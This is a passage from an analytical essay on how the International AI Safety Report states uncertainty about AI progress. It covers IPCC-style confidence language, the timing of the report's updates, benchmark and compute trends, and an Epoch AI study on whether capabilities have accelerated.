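Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell authors to assess a conditional finding separately from its condition, so "If recent trends continue" would need a companion sentence on how likely they are to continue. They warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that estimates can stay too close to earlier ones. As one remedy, they suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. They also want findings that are "not so general that they lose substantive meaning", and the three-speed formula does not meet that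 standard.

### Probabilities or false precision?

Probabilities would let a ministry weigh the chance of an outcome against the cost of preparing for it, which it cannot do if the report says only that the outcome "could" happen. They would also let later readers check how accurate the writers' judgments were. Standard terms would help even without exact numbers. Kause (2022) notes that climate and biodiversity bodies created such terms so that experts from different disciplines could describe evidence and uncertainty. The Safety Report needs them too, because its contributors range from computer scientists to economists. *AIS terminology proposal*, a post on LessWrong, recommends the IPCC's terms as a reasonable default for AI safety research.

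The objection is that the numbers would look more scientific than they are. Climate scientists can draw on physical models and long records, while AI forecasters have a few years of data and no accepted theory of how compute produces particular abilities. A committee's probability might therefore mostly reflect who was on the committee. People also tend to drop the caveats when they quote numbers, and the misreported 23% shows that even specialists can misread a percentage they collected themselves.

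This is a good argument against giving one probability for the overall pace of AI progress, but it does not justify the formula. When a variable is ambiguous or hard to measure, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to describe the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, and to explain what the outcome depends on, without assigning even a confidence level. The overall pace of progress is such a variable. The compute used in the largest training run and the length of software tasks are much better defined, so the writers could have given probability ranges for those.

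Using only evidence from the 2026 edition, the sentence that capabilities could advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly" might become:

The overall pace of AI progress over the next few years is uncertain (limited evidence, low agreement). A pace three times that of 2018–2024 is unlikely (low confidence). In a pilot survey, experts in AI forecasting gave it a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters gave it a median of 8%.

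The first brackets express what Bengio and colleagues already concede, that there is limited evidence for forecasting and little consensus. "Unlikely" covers both medians, although the superforecasters' median alone would count as "very unlikely". Confidence is low because this was only a pilot survey. The IPCC's guidance reserves low-confidence findings for areas of major concern, and a sudden acceleration in AI is surely one.

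Bengio cited no such survey in January 2025, so he could have written only the first sentence then. Almost no pace of progress could have contradicted that sentence. The second is easier to prove wrong, because if progress did triple in speed, readers could fairly conclude that the forecasters had underestimated it.

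## Revising the evidence between editions

A new model can make even a carefully worded estimate out of date before anyone reads it. Bengio and his writers stopped writing the first full edition on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI announced o3 fifteen days later. When the edition came out on 29 January 2025, it included a two-page note from Bengio near the front about the new results.

### The note on o3

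Bengio writes that o3 did significantly better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, and beat many human experts on some of them. On one test of abstract reasoning, it reached a level that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He takes the results as evidence that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate". He attributes the results to inference scaling, which may overcome some limits of earlier models. Inference scaling generally makes a model more expensive to use, but he cites DeepSeek's R1 as a sign that researchers are bringing the cost down.

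In the note, Bengio asks readers to remember, when reading the risk assessments, that AI has gained capabilities since his team wrote them. He mentions cyber attacks, biological attacks, the labour market, loss of control and energy use, which are five of the 14 subjects in the chapter on risks, but he does not say how much to adjust the assessment of any of them. The note did not change any figures, including the growth rates and projections in section 1.3. The statement that progress could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid also stayed the same, although Bengio had just given a reason to consider the faster outcomes more likely.

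Bengio had good reasons not to rewrite more. Changing the body would have meant another round of review by the panel and dozens of outside organisations. The evidence also consisted of OpenAI's own early test results for o3, and the version it later released scored much lower on FrontierMath. Bengio also noted that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew how o3 would perform on open-ended, real-world tasks. But he could have listed the few sentences in section 1.3 that he would now word differently, which would have taken half a page and needed no new research.

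### Why one report a year was not enough

The note was the only correction policymakers had until the First Key Update came out eight and a half months later, on 15 October 2025. That day, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, the lead writers of both updates and the 2026 edition, published an article with Bengio explaining the change of plan. They recall that in January, reasoning models such as o1 were new and their implications uncertain, but by October millions of people were using them every day. They argue that people get used to new abilities so quickly that it is hard to keep an accurate sense of how fast AI is improving.

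In the AAP press release *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio describes the October update as a "snapshot" and a bridge to the next full edition. Both updates were much smaller projects than a full edition. The October update lists 18 writers and the November update 13, compared with 33 for the 2026 edition, and no writer of either update came from Epoch AI or METR. The November update has 17 pages before its references, while the 2026 edition has 156.

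The Expert Advisory Panel and the senior advisers took part in both updates, as they do in a full edition. But neither update lists companies and civil society organisations that reviewed it. The October update thanks five people by name for comments, and the November update thanks three. Other outsiders may have helped without being named, since Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources names four Australian organisations that contributed to the first update. A lighter review is reasonable for an update that has to come out quickly, but readers should know that fewer people checked these figures.

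| Edition | Evidence cut-off | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | March 2024 or later, judging by its sources | May 2024 |
| First full report | 5 December 2024 (end of writing) | 29 January 2025 |
| First Key Update | Not stated; cites work from September 2025 | 15 October 2025 |
| Second Key Update | Not stated; cites work from about 1 November 2025 | 25 November 2025 |
| 2026 edition | End of November 2025 | 3 February 2026 |

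The updates contain fresher evidence than the full editions, which came out about eight and nine weeks after their cut-off dates. The updates should still have stated a cut-off. Without one, a reader who finds a September model missing cannot tell whether the writers thought it unimportant or had no time to assess it.

How long officials keep using an edition matters more than the delay before its publication. The newest evidence in the 2026 edition is now a year old, and no key update has followed it. The team published both updates and a full edition within 16 weeks, after a gap of more than eight months, and a ten-month gap followed. If important changes can take only weeks, as Bengio writes in the foreword to the October update, spacing the three publications evenly would have served governments better.

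### The trend evidence in the two updates

Most of the trend evidence in the October update is about what models can do. Besides METR's time horizon, Bengio gives results from two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software engineering problems, Epoch AI's data show the best score rising from about 40% in late 2024 to over 60%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from more than 100 fields, the best models answered about 26% correctly in August 2025, while models from early 2024 answered less than 5% correctly.

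In the article published the same day, Bengio and colleagues write that the leading score on Humanity's Last Exam was about 5% at the beginning of 2025. This implies that the gain took about eight months, while the update implies that it took about a year and a half. Both statements may be roughly true, since the update's is about older models.

Bengio qualifies the scores by citing an analysis in which models reproduced up to 35% of the text of SWE-bench Verified problems word for word, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other benchmarks. This suggests that the models had memorised some of the problems. He also reports that the best agents completed only 30% of 175 office tasks in a simulation of a small software company.

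The October update reports only one fact about training inputs from Epoch AI's database, that the four largest training runs so far all produced models released in 2025. It gives no growth rate for compute, data, algorithmic efficiency or cost, so a reader who had planned around the January projections could not tell from it whether they still held.

The Second Key Update, published in November, is about safeguards and risk management. It has no trends in compute, cost or task length, but it reports one trend in capabilities, that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones and the gap has shrunk. This matters for safeguards because people who download a model can remove its protections, so a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model could be available without them within a year. This finding, one of the update's main ones, is based on Stanford's *AI Index*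 for 2025 and a 2024 Epoch AI study that was at least 11 months old when the update came out.

### From larger models to better training

Bengio and his writers have also changed their account of why AI is improving. In 2024 they mainly credited larger models trained with more compute and data, although the interim report already mentioned large gains from work done after pre-training. The January 2025 note added that inference scaling, which uses more compute when a model is run, "may" allow further advances. By October, Bengio was writing that new training techniques and inference scaling had primarily driven the latest improvements, "rather than simply training larger models".

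The most important of these techniques is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as proofs or programs. It makes a model better at breaking a hard problem into steps, and it does not require a larger dataset.

It is less clear how much of the progress came from these methods. In the introduction to the October update, Bengio attributes it "primarily" to them, but later he writes "in significant part". In their article, he, Clare and Prunkl go further and write that the gains came "largely without the need for larger training runs". Bengio and colleagues are most cautious in the 2026 edition, where they write that improvements "increasingly" come from techniques applied after initial training, and that more compute for the initial training still helps. This wording is the easiest to defend, because the four largest training runs in history took place during the same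 period and Bengio offers no estimate of how much they contributed.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that the change suggests there are more clever techniques to discover, and that capabilities are therefore more likely to keep improving than to plateau. One successful technique is fairly weak evidence that others exist, but this forecast is a clear judgement from the three people in charge of the 2026 edition. In the edition itself, less than four months later, they listed a plateau among the plausible paths and reported little expert consensus on which was most likely. An official who read only the edition would not have learned that its Chair and lead writers thought continued improvement more likely.

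### Why training compute is now a weaker guide

Writing a token takes about two operations for each weight in use, so the compute for an answer is roughly

inference compute ≈ 2 × N × T

where N is the number of weights in use and T is the number of tokens the model writes. With 100 billion weights, a direct answer of 500 tokens takes about 10^14 FLOP. If the same model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it takes about 10^16. The longer attempt may solve a problem that the short one gets wrong, but the model's training compute is the same in both cases. Bengio and colleagues point out that the capabilities of such a model can therefore change after its developer has finished building it.

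Distillation weakens the link further. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. The student's training compute does not include the compute used to create the teacher, so a regulator who looks only at the student's total could mistake a powerful model for a minor one. Distillation cannot advance the frontier by itself, because somebody has to build the teacher first, but it can spread frontier abilities to developers with far less compute.

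Test results and time horizons have taken over much of the role that training compute had in the interim report. They are closer to what governments want to know, but researchers can measure them only once a model exists, while outsiders can estimate future growth in training compute from chip orders and plans for power stations. Test results also depend on how much compute the model used during the test. In the caption to the chart of o3's scores, Bengio notes that o3 and some other recent models benefited from extra computation, but he does not say how much. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement came from a better model rather than from more computation per question.

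The evidence in the 2026 edition only partly reflects its explanation of recent AI progress. Section 1.1 explains that recent gains increasingly come from post-training and inference, but the key information in section 1.3 begins with a possible 125-fold increase in training compute. Bengio and colleagues give no growth rate for post-training compute or for the compute that models use to answer questions. Companies publish little about either, so there may have been no good figure to cite. The edition could have listed this among its evidence gaps.

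### What readers of the 2026 edition miss

Two months after the 2026 edition came out, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up, using four measures: METR's 50% time horizon, Epoch AI's general capabilities index, a mathematics index built from several benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine learning tasks.

For each measure, they compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. They fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted later results, then added one more data point and repeated. They judged the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months. This is a better test than asking which curve fits best afterwards, because a flexible curve can fit old data closely and still predict badly.

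Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictions for these three came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI uses the logarithm of the time horizon, so the horizon doubles in half the time when the line is twice as steep.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, because a single straight line predicted its results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The benchmark also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change in the trend.

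The three positive results are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where developers have tried hardest to improve, so they are not independent confirmations. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, and the researchers could not settle on an exact growth rate as a result. Because developers began using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning at about the same time, the study cannot show which caused the change.

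Even with these limits, the finding changes how to read the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues treat a dramatic acceleration as a possibility for the years to 2030, but if Epoch AI is right, one acceleration had already begun in 2024. "Current rates" in the edition could then mean either the average of the past six years, which its projection of task length uses, or the faster pace since reasoning models appeared. A ministry watching for an acceleration may not realise that its baseline is too slow for mathematics and programming. It would also miss the WeirdML V2 result, part of the limited evidence on whether the faster pace extends to other conditions. Bengio's team could have told policymakers about both the baseline and the WeirdML V2 result in a note as short as the one on o3.
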